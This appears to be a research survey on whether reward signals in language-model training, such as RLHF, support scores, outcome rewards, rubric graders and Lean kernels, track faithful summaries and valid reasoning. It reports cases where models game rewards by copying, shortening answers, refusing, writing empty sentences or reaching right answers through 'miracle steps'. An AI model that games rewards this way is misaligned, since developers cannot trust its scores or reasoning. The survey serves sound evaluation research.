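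Human ratings can also depart from the standard. Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors barely lowered people's scores. In a check that suggests one reason, they showed annotators some responses that a model had written for a different request. The mismatch makes a response irrelevant but doesn't make its claims less true, yet annotators also marked these responses as less factual. They probably formed a general impression first and let it influence their judgment of particular errors. If so, they would judge errors in a pleasing summary more leniently.

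That evidence is about raters, and Hosking and colleagues had only a preliminary result on the effect of training. Outputs that sounded more assertive got higher ratings (a correlation of 0.68), and Llama 2 13B, which had been through RLHF, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality, though the two models differ in many ways besides RLHF. Since people miss more errors in assertive text, training could plausibly make errors harder to notice by making outputs more assertive.

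Testing whether preference training makes summaries less faithful requires comparing similar models with and without it. Ye and colleagues did this for Reddit summaries, as did Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024) in *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*. Both used AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well the source text supports a summary, with a top score of 100.

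| Model | Study | Before preference training | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | Ye and colleagues | 84.9 | 73.1 |
| GPT-J | Ye and colleagues | 89.6 | 81.5 |
| GPT-J | Choi and colleagues | 89.2 | 83.1 |
| LLaMA 3.2 | Ye and colleagues | 91.4 | 90.2 |

The scores fell in every row, but this is weaker evidence than four separate results would be, because both studies tested the same publicly available GPT-J model after RLHF. The drop for LLaMA is also small. Results for GPT-J also differ between measures. RLHF lowered the model's score on FactCC, an older classifier, from 64 to 54 in the study by Choi and colleagues but raised it from 31 to 34 in the one by Ye and colleagues.

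The training method seems to matter too. Choi and colleagues also trained GPT-J on Stiennon and colleagues' human comparisons using direct preference optimisation, which trains the model to favour the preferred summary in each pair without a separate reward model. AlignScore fell only from 89.2 to 88.1, so the preferences themselves needn't do much damage. More of the damage may come from optimising a learned reward, or simply from training that moves the model further from where it started.

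The original RLHF summaries don't look unfaithful either. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) ran an entailment classifier on the summaries released by Stiennon and colleagues. It classified 94.6% of them as consistent with the source text, compared with 94.1% of summaries from Roit and colleagues' own supervised model, even though the RLHF summaries were about a third longer and so had more room for mistakes. The two models had different starting points, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF. Overall, the evidence suggests that training on preferences can make summaries less faithful, but the size of the effect varies a lot and may be close to zero with careful labelling.

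### Training on an automatic support score

Roit and colleagues wanted to reward support directly. They used BBC articles from the XSum dataset, in which each article's first sentence serves as the reference summary and the rest as the source. The first sentence often contains facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat, so a model that imitates these references learns to add unsupported details. They started with an 11-billion-parameter model trained this way and rewarded it with the log-probability, according to an entailment classifier, that the article implies the summary, along with a KL penalty.

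| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier accepts the summary as supported | 63.9% | 94.7% |
| People judge it supported | 27.3% | 56.6% |
| People judge that it covers the important information | 61.6% | 78.0% |
| People judge it concise | 35.0% | 61.0% |
| Average length in tokens | 21.7 | 17.7 |

The classifier was too lenient, since it accepted nearly all the final summaries while people accepted little more than half. But it was about as lenient before training. Its acceptance rate rose by 31 percentage points and the human rate by 29, so most of the improvement in the reward seems to have been real. This comparison is approximate because the human figures come from 100 articles and the classifier's from the whole test set.

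The errors that remained were mostly ones the classifier couldn't detect. People found 39 of the 100 summaries unsupported, usually because of a small addition such as a name, a number or a job title. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador. He had been an ambassador, but the article didn't mention it. The classifier may have accepted the claim because it had learned the fact elsewhere. If so, the reward would teach the model to add true but unsupported details.

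The model also made its summaries better supported by making them less specific. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the classifier changed its verdict during training, nearly always from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail. For example, it first wrote that two people had been arrested "on suspicion of manslaughter" after a boy's death, but later left out the reason for the arrests. In 13 cases, it had replaced a detail with something vaguer, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts. Omitting a detail like the reason for an arrest harms coverage, but raters thought that the summaries as a whole covered the important information better than before.

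The same reward had worse results in a much smaller model, with 220 million parameters. The model's summaries shrank to half the length of the reference summaries, presumably because a very short summary contains little that a classifier could reject.

Rewarding support also increased copying, but only slightly. The share of summary words that also appear in the article rose from 69% to 75%, and a measure of the length of copied passages rose from 0.79 to 0.98. The model wrote single-sentence summaries, which offer fewer opportunities to copy than longer texts. It had also learned to paraphrase, and the KL penalty kept it fairly close to that style.

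### Copying as a way to earn reward

Pham and colleagues studied models that answer questions at length from a few retrieved passages. This task resembles summarisation in that the source must support what the model writes. The reward $R$ is the share of an answer's sentences that a checker accepts as supported by the passages. A sentence counts as copied if at least half of its words belong to runs of five or more words taken from the passages.

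Let $\rho$ be the share of copied sentences in an answer, and let $s_c$ and $s_a$ be the shares of copied and self-written sentences that the checker accepts. Then

$$R = \rho s_c + (1-\rho)s_a = s_a + \rho(s_c - s_a).$$

As long as the checker accepts copied sentences more often than self-written ones, the model can raise its reward by copying more. Human annotators labeled about 131,000 machine-written sentences and marked errors in 12.2% of the self-written ones and 1.9% of the copied ones. A checker that agreed with these labels would have $s_a = 0.878$ and $s_c = 0.981$. Raising $\rho$ from 0.2 to 0.9 would then increase the reward from about 0.90 to 0.97, although the model's own sentences would be no more reliable. To get the same increase without copying more, the model would have to cut the error rate in its own sentences from 12.2% to about 3%.

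The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward with GRPO. They also tried adding a KL penalty or a penalty for copying. These are the results on ASQA, a collection of ambiguous factual questions. The last column gives the share of expected short answers that appear in the model's longer answers.

| Training | Reward | Words copied | Length in words | Refusals | Expected answers included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
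| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Support reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With copying penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

With the support reward alone, the model's responses were almost perfectly supported, but they were a fifth of their former length and contained far fewer of the expected answers. Each penalty blocked one easy way to earn reward but left others open. The KL penalty stopped the increase in copying, but refusals more than doubled. With the penalty for copying, the model refused most questions and wrote more empty sentences, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song, which the checker accepts based on the question alone.

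Copying isn't always a fault in a summary. Stiennon and colleagues found that their labelers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its reference summary. A copied sentence is usually supported, and some readers want exact quotations. Here, though, the model had mostly learned to write less, and a developer would misread its reward of 98.9% as a sign that it had learned to support what it writes.

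GRPO makes this worse by giving every sentence in an answer the same credit. Suppose two answers each have two well-supported sentences in the model's own words, plus a third sentence that is copied in the first answer and unsupported in the second. Their rewards are 1 and 2/3. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, every sentence in the first answer gets +1, including the copied one, and every sentence in the second gets −1, including the two good ones.

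The proposed remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit, scores each sentence separately. A sentence gets no credit if the model copied it, if the question alone supports it, or if the checker gives it a probability $p$ of 0.5 or less of being supported. Otherwise its credit is $1 + \log_2 p$, which is 0.58 at $p = 0.75$ and 0.93 at $p = 0.95$. Training then compares each sentence with all the sentences sampled for the same question. If the checker gives $p = 1$ to the four good sentences in the example, each gets about +0.7, while the copied sentence and the unsupported one get −1.4. Training therefore no longer penalizes a good sentence for a bad one in the same answer, or rewards a copied sentence for the good ones around it.

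Pham and colleagues tested the method on four models and five collections of questions, three of them kept out of training. In the median case, it reduced the error rate in the model's own sentences by 38% and increased the number of supported sentences it wrote by 46%. It did not increase copying, refusals or empty sentences in any of the 20 combinations of model and collection. Other methods reduced the error rate by 31% to 36%, but nearly always increased one of these. Two language models that judged whole answers rated the trained models' answers about as highly as the original models' answers.

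Human evaluators confirmed a modest improvement for one model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 250 questions. They found 24.8% of its sentences unsupported after training, compared with 33.2% before. The method gives no credit for admitting that the passages don't contain the answer, so the trained models refuse less often even when they should. It also counts a close paraphrase as the model's own writing, although the researchers found fewer near-copies than before in 17 of the 20 combinations.

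### Training on what a later reader can do

A summary is often useful because someone has to continue from it without the original. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, based a reward on this idea. They used a language model, the solver, that reasons through hard problems at length and gets less reliable as its text grows. About every 4,096 tokens, a second model summarises most of this reasoning in at most 512 tokens. The solver then continues from the summary and the last 128 tokens of its own text. Cao and Xie trained only the summariser.

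They could have rewarded summaries that led to correct final answers, but whether the solver succeeds depends on much besides the summary. Instead, they had the solver continue eight times from the full text and measured how well it could predict the same continuations from the summary. For each token in a continuation, the difference is

$$\Delta = \log P(\text{token} \mid \text{summary}) - \log P(\text{token} \mid \text{full text}).$$

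If the summary preserves everything the solver needs, $\Delta$ is about zero. If something is missing or wrong, the solver assigns a lower probability to the original continuation and $\Delta$ is negative.

A plain average of these differences strongly favoured summaries that copied the end of the reasoning, probably because the next few words depend mostly on the last few lines. Cao and Xie therefore gave more weight to tokens that the solver predicted badly from the ending alone. If the solver gives a token a probability of 0.8 after the full text, 0.2 after only the ending and 0.6 after the summary, the token's weight is $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ and its $\Delta$ is $-0.29$. A token gets no weight if the solver predicts it as well from the ending as from the full text. They also replaced positive differences with zero, so a summary gets no extra credit for making the solver more certain than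 the full text did.

The summaries became more faithful, even though the reward includes no check of whether their statements are true to the source. Fixed programs extracted items from each summary and compared them with the original reasoning.

| Task | Items absent from or inconsistent with the source | Source items kept |
|---|---|---|
| Maths, 4-billion-parameter solver | 29.5% → 6.8% | 22% → 27% |
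| Maths, 1.5-billion-parameter solver | 31.6% → 15.5% | 23% → 24% |
| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 20.7% → 6.7% | 23% → 38% |
| Sokoban (box-pushing puzzles) | 3.3% → 0.9% | 53% → 59% |
| Futoshiki (number puzzles) | 12.3% → 2.4% | 33% → 57% |

Brevity explains only part of this. When the researchers limited the untrained summariser to 128 tokens, its rate of bad items on maths with the larger solver fell to 13.0%, but it kept only 11% of the source items. The trained summariser did better on both measures. The solver's accuracy was also higher with the trained summariser in all nine main comparisons, by up to 12 percentage points on the puzzles but no more than 2 on maths.

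In another experiment, training improved something close to emphasis. The solver had to do 64 separate multiplications, with summaries along the way. In one run, the untrained summariser accurately described the multiplication in progress but made it look like the whole task, so the solver answered that one and stopped. After training, 90% of summaries reported which problems were finished, up from 52%, and the solver's overall accuracy rose from 73% to 82%.

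This outcome signal helped maintain the standard of correctness because it compares what the solver does after reading the summary with what it would have done after reading the source. An invented result usually changes the solver's next steps, which lowers the reward. A user's thumbs-up doesn't include this comparison, because a user who hasn't read the article can't know how it would have changed their opinion.

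Rewarding correct final answers would have encouraged less faithful summaries. If the original reasoning contains the slip 7 × 8 = 54, a faithful summary has to keep the 54, but a summariser rewarded for correct final answers would do better to write 56 without mentioning the change. Under the reward that Cao and Xie used, that correction would normally lower the reward, because the continuations from the full text were based on 54, unless the solver would have noticed and corrected the slip anyway.

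The method encourages accuracy only in the details the solver uses. The summariser isn't penalised for getting other details wrong, so a summary trained for one reader may be unfaithful in ways that matter to another. The invented £2 million in the bridge summary wouldn't affect a driver planning a route, but it would mislead a taxpayer. The solver must also handle the full source well, or the summariser learns to reproduce its errors. The summariser might also eventually find wording that steers the solver correctly but would mislead a person. Cao and Xie trained for only 80 steps, which may be too few for such wording to appear.

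### How faithful current models are

Current models still make mistakes when given the source. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, people rated human-written summaries as more faithful than those by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which are no longer the newest models. Before Pham and colleagues' extra training, the passages didn't support 2% to 6% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself across the five collections. For the older and smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the range was 12% to 41%. These figures are for long answers to questions and may not apply to news articles or scientific papers. They also come from an automatic judge set to count only clear errors. On one collection, it flagged 28% of the sentences that Llama-3.1-8B wrote itself, while people found 33% unsupported.

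Small error rates add up over a whole summary. Qwen3.5-9B's average error rate was 4.7% per sentence, so if errors were independent, about 21% of five-sentence summaries in its own words would contain at least one. With Authored-Sentence Credit, the average fell to 2.9%, and the same calculation gives about 14%. Errors probably cluster in difficult documents, which would mean fewer summaries with errors but more errors in each.

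## Do correct final answers come from valid reasoning?

A student simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both 6s and gets 1/4. The answer is right, but the method is wrong because it would turn 13/39 into 1/9 instead of 1/3. Another student divides both numbers by 16 and also gets 1/4. A grader that only compares the final answer with a key gives both students full marks.

Language models also reach correct answers through invalid reasoning. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026) gives an example from a very small model, which had to find the volume of the region where $|x+y+z| + |x+y-z| \le 8$ and $x, y, z \ge 0$. The left side equals twice the larger of $x+y$ and $z$, so the region is a prism with a triangular base of area 8 and a height of 4, and its volume is 32. The model instead described a flat square with two corners at negative coordinates.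 It calculated the square's area as 256 instead of 128, then divided by 8 without justification and got 32.

RLVR would usually give this solution the same reward as the correct derivation. Whether training still favours valid reasoning depends on how often flawed reasoning gets the right answer.

### Valid, sufficient and used

Besides being valid, reasoning can be sufficient, meaning a reader could work out the answer from the written text alone. The model used its reasoning if the text led it to the answer, so that cutting the text short would have changed its answer.

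Reasoning can be valid, sufficient to produce the answer, or actually used to reach it, without being all three. When a student reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the 6s, the reasoning is invalid, but it is sufficient to produce the answer, and the student used it. "Use the formula for the volume of a prism" is valid advice but doesn't contain enough to produce a number. A model that remembers an answer from its training data and then writes out a textbook derivation has given valid and sufficient reasoning that it didn't use to reach the answer.

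A proof meets the standard if it is valid and complete, however its author found it. But developers and users often read a model's reasoning to learn why it gave an answer, and this only works if the reasoning produced the answer.

### Miracle steps

For *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on maths problems with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Four annotators with training in advanced mathematics then read four of the model's solutions to each of 170 problems. They found that 131 of these solutions, about a fifth, reached the right answer through flawed reasoning.

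| Type of flaw | Example | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked conditions | Dividing by $x$ without checking that it isn't zero | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Crossing out the 6s in 16/64 | 22 |
| Generalising from a few cases | Testing $n = 1, 2, 3$ and declaring a rule for all $n$ | 21 |
| Miracle steps | Writing the correct answer after confused working, with no justification | 21 |
| Unproved assumptions | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral, which happens to be true | 18 |
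| Errors that don't affect the answer | Finding $x = -5$ instead of 5 when the question asks for $\lvert x \rvert$ | 15 |

These flaws aren't equally serious. A teacher might take off one mark for an unchecked condition but wouldn't accept a miracle step at all.

The researchers suspected that miracle steps come from memory. To test this, they had the model answer without reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other flaws. The difference fits the memory explanation, but the researchers acknowledge that it is only a correlation. A model with 64 tries also has a good chance of guessing a small whole number, so some of the right answers may not have been memorised.

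Stronger models made similar mistakes on 32 problems that the researchers had chosen because the small model only ever solved them by flawed reasoning. The reasoning was flawed in 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. These rates would be lower on ordinary problems. One problem asked how many pairs of positive numbers satisfy a certain equation. Claude found one pair by trial, failed to find others and concluded that there was only one. The answer was correct, but the search did not rule out other pairs, so a correct answer of "1" can be weak evidence of valid reasoning.

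### Rewarding the derivation with a rubric

The same researchers replaced the outcome reward with a score for the whole solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each training problem that penalised unjustified jumps and unchecked conditions but allowed any valid method. A smaller model learned to apply these schemes and scored each solution from 0 to 10.

Pass@1024 is the share of problems for which at least one of 1,024 attempts ends in the right answer. Verified Pass@1024 counts a problem only if Gemini 2.5 Pro also accepts the reasoning in such an attempt. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems from an American school competition, verified Pass@1024 was 26.7% with the outcome reward and 62.6% with the rubric reward.

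Ordinary Pass@1024 also rose, from about 58% to 84%, so the gap between the ordinary and verified scores narrowed only from 31 to 21 points. Most of the improvement in the verified score came from solving more problems. One sound solution in 1,024 is enough to count as a success, so a high verified score doesn't mean that a typical solution is sound.

The kinds of flaws also changed. Across the four test sets, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and unchecked conditions from 232 to 113. Errors that don't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, probably because the model now wrote longer solutions, with more side calculations and checks that could go wrong.

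Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes, scored the examples that trained the smaller grader and judged the final results, so the rubric-trained model may simply have learned to write solutions that Gemini scores highly. A comparison with human judgments makes this less likely. Gemini rejected 17% of the solutions that people accepted, and the rate was similar for the outcome-trained model (16%) and the rubric-trained one (17%). These rejections probably make both verified scores too low without explaining the difference between them. The rubric grader also made errors, and 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks were flawed.

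### Does the model use the reasoning it writes?

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured the other two properties. To find out whether a model used its reasoning, they cut the text off after each token and made the model answer immediately. Let $T$ be the number of tokens in the reasoning, and let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives its eventual answer after only the first $k$ of them. The causal importance of the reasoning is

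$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far apart the two probabilities are. If the model is as sure of its answer before reasoning as it is afterwards, CIR is 0. If the probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 halfway through, CIR is about 0.27 (with logarithms to base 2).

To measure sufficiency, they removed the answer from the reasoning and gave the rest to another model, GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning scores 1 if GPT-4o-mini gives the same answer both times and 0 otherwise. The test is lenient and doesn't check validity, so invalid reasoning such as crossing out the 6s would pass.

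The researchers trained models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on 40 tasks such as rotating a matrix, solving small sudokus and geometry. For Qwen2.5-3B, causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1. In an extreme case, a Llama model trained on a number puzzle ended up writing only "reasoning process here", a placeholder from its instructions, before giving its answer.

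CIR can be low even when the model relies on its reasoning. If the probability jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 after the first fifth of the text and the model spends the rest checking its work, CIR is only about 0.11, even though the model relied on that first fifth. A second experiment largely resolves this ambiguity. Yu and colleagues trained the same model on the same tasks to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, accuracy with and without reasoning differed by only about 5 percentage points on average. On the other tasks, accuracy was 18 points higher with reasoning. So on many of these puzzles the model didn't need its written reasoning, and the reward gave it no incentive to keep that reasoning informative.

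Both measures reliably rose when training improved accuracy by more than 50 points. They also rose on the hardest level of the MATH dataset, where accuracy went from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Outcome training can therefore make a model's reasoning more useful on problems the model can't solve without reasoning.

Yu and colleagues found two remedies. The first is to train the model on examples of good reasoning before reinforcement learning. They tested this on eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero, using worked explanations by o3-mini with the final answers left out. With 64 explanations, causal importance after reinforcement learning was about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and sufficiency was about 0.65 instead of less than 0.1. Larger sets of explanations also raised accuracy, from about 30% to between 50% and 63%.

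The other remedy is to add one of the two measures to the reward for a correct answer. Rewarding either measure generally improved both and left accuracy about the same. A model could pass the sufficiency test just by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also tested a version that removes restatements of the question, and most of the improvement remained. However, neither remedy rewards validity, so a model could still receive the full bonus for a derivation that is clear and influential but wrong.

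### Final answers compared with graded proofs

In early 2025, models that did very well on competitions with numerical answers did badly when people marked their proofs. In *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the marks on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs, and most other models earned less than 5%. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) found that o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 relied on heuristic shortcuts in olympiad problems. But olympiad proofs are harder than most numerical problems, so low marks could mean that the models could not solve them. A fairer test is to mark both the final answer and the reasoning on the same problems.

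*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' correct answers came from valid reasoning, using 200 new problems by former International Mathematical Olympiad medallists. The model had to find the best constant in an inequality or choose the right relation between two expressions from six options, rather than prove an inequality. Language models then checked each solution for four kinds of flaw, such as logical gaps and reliance on special cases. When a solution had to pass every check as well as have the right answer, accuracy fell by up to 65.5 percentage points. By this standard, o1 scored 8% and o3 levelled off at about 31%.

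The problem is probably somewhat smaller than these numbers suggest. A solution failed if any checker rejected it, and the checker for calculation errors agreed with human labels only 71% of the time. Multiple choice also inflates the final-answer score, because a random guess is right one time in six.

In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) took problems from a benchmark that normally checks only the final answer and had human judges mark the proofs in solutions whose answers were correct. Most of the judges were former IMO contestants or finalists in their national selections. Requiring a correct proof lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by only 8%, but lowered o3's by almost 30%, to 59.5%. The two models had similar final-answer scores, so no one could have told from those scores which one wrote better proofs.

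The low marks from early 2025 are out of date as a measure of what models can prove. Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) note in *RefGrader* that by October 2025 leading systems were solving five of the six problems from that year's IMO, which requires full proofs. The difference between o3 and Gemini is more likely to remain relevant, because it distinguishes the ability to find an answer from the ability to justify it.

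### Why answer rewards can favour sound reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding right answers also encourages right reasoning. (This is a different group from the one that studied misleading arguments.) Let $p$ be the share of a model's attempts with sound reasoning, $\alpha$ the chance that sound reasoning ends in the right answer, and $\beta$ the same chance for flawed reasoning. The average reward is

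$$\mu = p\alpha + (1-p)\beta.$$

After GRPO's usual adjustment, with $\sigma$ as the standard deviation of the rewards, attempts with sound reasoning get on average

$$\frac{\alpha - \mu}{\sigma} = \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},$$

and attempts with flawed reasoning get $-p(\alpha-\beta)/\sigma$. If $\alpha$ is greater than $\beta$, the first number is positive and the second is negative, so Wen and colleagues conclude that training makes sound reasoning more common.

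The assumption that $\alpha > \beta$ usually holds, since a sound derivation nearly always ends in the right answer. It can fail if a crude checker rejects correct answers in an unexpected form, or if a model's flawed reasoning happens to produce right answers on a particular kind of problem. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training could then reinforce the flawed reasoning.

However, valid derivations can become more common, as the theorem predicts, without making up a larger share of the right answers. In the earlier example, 10% of a model's attempts are valid derivations and another 30% reach the right answer by invalid reasoning, so $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is one third. Attempts with flawed reasoning get −0.14 on average, but those that reach the right answer get +1.22, the same as valid derivations, while the rest get −0.82. In the ideal policy, valid derivations therefore become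 more common, but their share of the right answers stays the same.

In Rad and colleagues' mathematical model of GRPO, the lucky solutions would displace the valid derivations because the lucky ones start out more common. The theorem identifies a real pressure towards sound reasoning, but we need experiments to find out how strong it is.

### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Earlier research had found that RLVR makes a model more likely to be right on its first attempt, but that the original model catches up if both get enough attempts. Some researchers concluded that RLVR only makes a model find its existing solutions faster. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the original model's successes after many attempts were guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 tries.

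They therefore used CoT-Pass@K, the share of problems for which at least one of $K$ attempts has both the right answer and correct reasoning. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer.) They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with RLVR. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the original model caught up in ordinary Pass@K as $K$ grew, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead in CoT-Pass@K for every $K$ up to 1,024. The gap was largest on AIME 2025, whose problems were released after the original model's training data was collected. The advantage was less clear on two easier sets, and there was none on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

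An 8-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judged the reasoning. It checked each solution several times, and the advantage on AIME persisted whether a solution needed one favourable verdict to pass or needed all of them. The researchers also inspected some of the difficult cases themselves. But they note that the trained model might just have learned to write reasoning in which this judge can't find errors.

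Another of their experiments reduces this worry. They trained fresh copies of Qwen2.5-32B to imitate reasoning from different stages of RLVR. Copies that learned from later stages did better on new problems, and those that learned from the final model almost matched it. The later reasoning must have contained something useful besides a style that the judge scored highly.

When Wen and colleagues repeated the training, reasoning began to improve within the first 20 steps. After 400 steps, the model answered most of the training questions correctly nearly every time, but for the median question only about 70% of the right answers had sound reasoning. Training can't fix the other 30% at that point, because when every attempt at a question reaches the right answer, all get the same reward and GRPO has nothing to reinforce or discourage.

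*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR improves behaviour by changing which outputs a model produces and doesn't reshape its internal representations of errors in arithmetic reasoning. This is compatible with the AIME results, because a model can write sound derivations more often without getting better at representing what is wrong with unsound ones.

### How easily can the model guess?

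*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares how often correct answers come with flawed reasoning in two tasks. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, this happened very rarely. In the other task, models read two responses to a request, criticised them and chose the better one. The critique behind a correct choice was flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter model trained for this kind of judging.

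They attribute the difference to the number of possible answers. Bad reasoning is unlikely to produce the right number when there are thousands of possibilities, but random guessing picks the better of two responses half the time.

If sound reasoning always gives the right answer, the share of right answers that come from flawed reasoning is $(1-p)\beta / \big(p + (1-p)\beta\big)$, where $p$ is the probability that the reasoning is sound and $\beta$ is the probability that flawed reasoning gives the right answer. The table shows this share for easy, medium and hard problems.

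| Attempts with sound reasoning | Flawed reasoning is right 1% of the time | Right 17% of the time (six options) | Right 50% of the time (two options) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% | 2% | 5% |
| 50% | 1% | 14% | 33% |
| 10% | 8% | 60% | 82% |

A capable model on MATH-500 is near the top left of the table, where the final answer is a good test of the reasoning. Judging pairs of responses is in the right-hand column. A weak model on the multiple-choice inequalities could be near the bottom of the middle column, where most right answers are lucky. Memorization has the same effect as having few options, because a model that remembers an answer can give it even when its reasoning is invalid.

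Developers can therefore make an outcome reward more informative by choosing questions carefully. Wang and colleagues note that some developers already remove multiple-choice questions from their training data or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer. Developers can't do this when the task is to choose between two responses, so Wang and colleagues added a reward for critiques that make the same main points as a human critique. The added reward improved both the critiques and the choices.

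### Hard problems

The table also shows that a larger share of correct answers comes from flawed reasoning when sound reasoning is rare. Chen, He and Zhao observed this in training, on problems that a model initially got right less than 10% of the time. With RLVR, accuracy improved steadily on some of these problems. On others it never did, even though the model occasionally got them right and earned the reward. The problems without steady improvement made up 17% to 30% of the hard problems, depending on the model.

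GPT-5-mini scored the reasoning behind correct answers to each kind of problem. The reasoning was best on the easy problems and worst on those where the model being trained never improved. During training, the reasoning got much better on the hard problems that the model was learning to solve, but stayed poor on many of the others. Giving every problem the same share of correct answers in each update didn't help, and neither did removing the KL penalty. With longer training, rewards suddenly rose on some of the problems that hadn't improved, while performance on new problems dropped, which suggests that the model had memorised those answers.

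These models were small, with at most 3 billion parameters, and a stronger model would find different problems hard. But the pattern helps explain why Wen and colleagues saw reasoning improve on average while a sizeable share of flawed solutions remained. A model can often use a sound method on many problems and earn rewards on all of them, but it learns little from a lucky solution that it can apply to other problems.

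### Who grades the reasoning?

Studies disagree partly because their graders make different errors. If a judge wrongly rejects 17% of sound solutions, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did in the study of miracle steps, the measured rate of flawed reasoning among right answers will be 17% even when none of it is flawed. A lenient judge will miss some flawed reasoning. Studies also differ in what they count as a flaw. The annotators in that study counted dividing by $x$ without checking that $x$ isn't zero, which another grader might accept.

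Wang and colleagues used a different standard for each of their two tasks. A model compared maths solutions with a reference solution, and critiques of response pairs with a critique written by a person. An accurate critique could fail if it missed the person's main point, so some of the 26% to 44% of critiques that failed were trivial or unusual rather than false. Guessing probably explains much of the difference between the tasks, but not necessarily all of it.

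Expert judges in the Open Proof Corpus agreed on 90.4% of the proofs that two of them marked, which implies that each was wrong about 5% of the time. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. The majority verdict from five GPT-5 runs matched the human judges on 90.8% of a test set. However, Dekoninck and colleagues tested four models on proofs that the models themselves had written, and three judged these less accurately than any other model's proofs. This would be a problem for a developer who uses the same model as policy and grader.

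Grading is harder when a proof can earn partial marks. Mahdavi and colleagues found that models reliably identified incorrect solutions but were poorly calibrated when they awarded partial credit. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, October 2026) tested 20 models as graders of olympiad solutions that experts had already marked, and concluded that even the best had considerable room for improvement. Developers can train better graders, or have models write formal proofs so that a program can check every step.

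## Does machine checking settle whether a proof is valid?

Lean is a programming language in which people and models can write mathematical proofs. A small program inside it, called the kernel, checks every step and rejects the proof if any doesn't follow. A model that tried to simplify 16/64 by crossing out the 6s would first have to prove that crossing out matching digits always works, which is impossible because the rule is false. If a developer rewards only proofs that the kernel accepts, the outcome signal is almost the same as the internal standard. But the kernel doesn't check whether the model proved the right theorem or whether the grading program around the kernel works properly, and developers have accidentally rewarded models for exploiting both gaps.

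### What the kernel certifies

Before anyone can prove a claim in Lean, someone has to translate it into a formal statement. The claim that the sum of two even integers is even becomes:

```lean
theorem even_sum (m n : ℤ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) : Even (m + n)
```

The brackets introduce two integers and the assumptions that both are even. The part after the last colon is the conclusion. To prove it, we need a number that gives $m+n$ when added to itself. If $m = a + a$ and $n = b + b$, that number is $a + b$.

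*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) describes how Lean handles a proof. The proof's author writes a series of commands, called tactics, that reduce the goal to simpler goals until none is left. In a process called elaboration, Lean turns these commands into a fully detailed proof, which its kernel then checks. Elaboration is complicated and can go wrong, but its mistakes do no harm as long as the kernel actually checks the output.

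The kernel certifies only that a proof establishes a particular formal statement, as Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) stress in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*. Let $x$ be a problem in ordinary language, $s$ its formal statement and $y$ a proof. Whether the model has solved the problem is then

$$S(x,y) = F(x,s) \times V(s,y),$$

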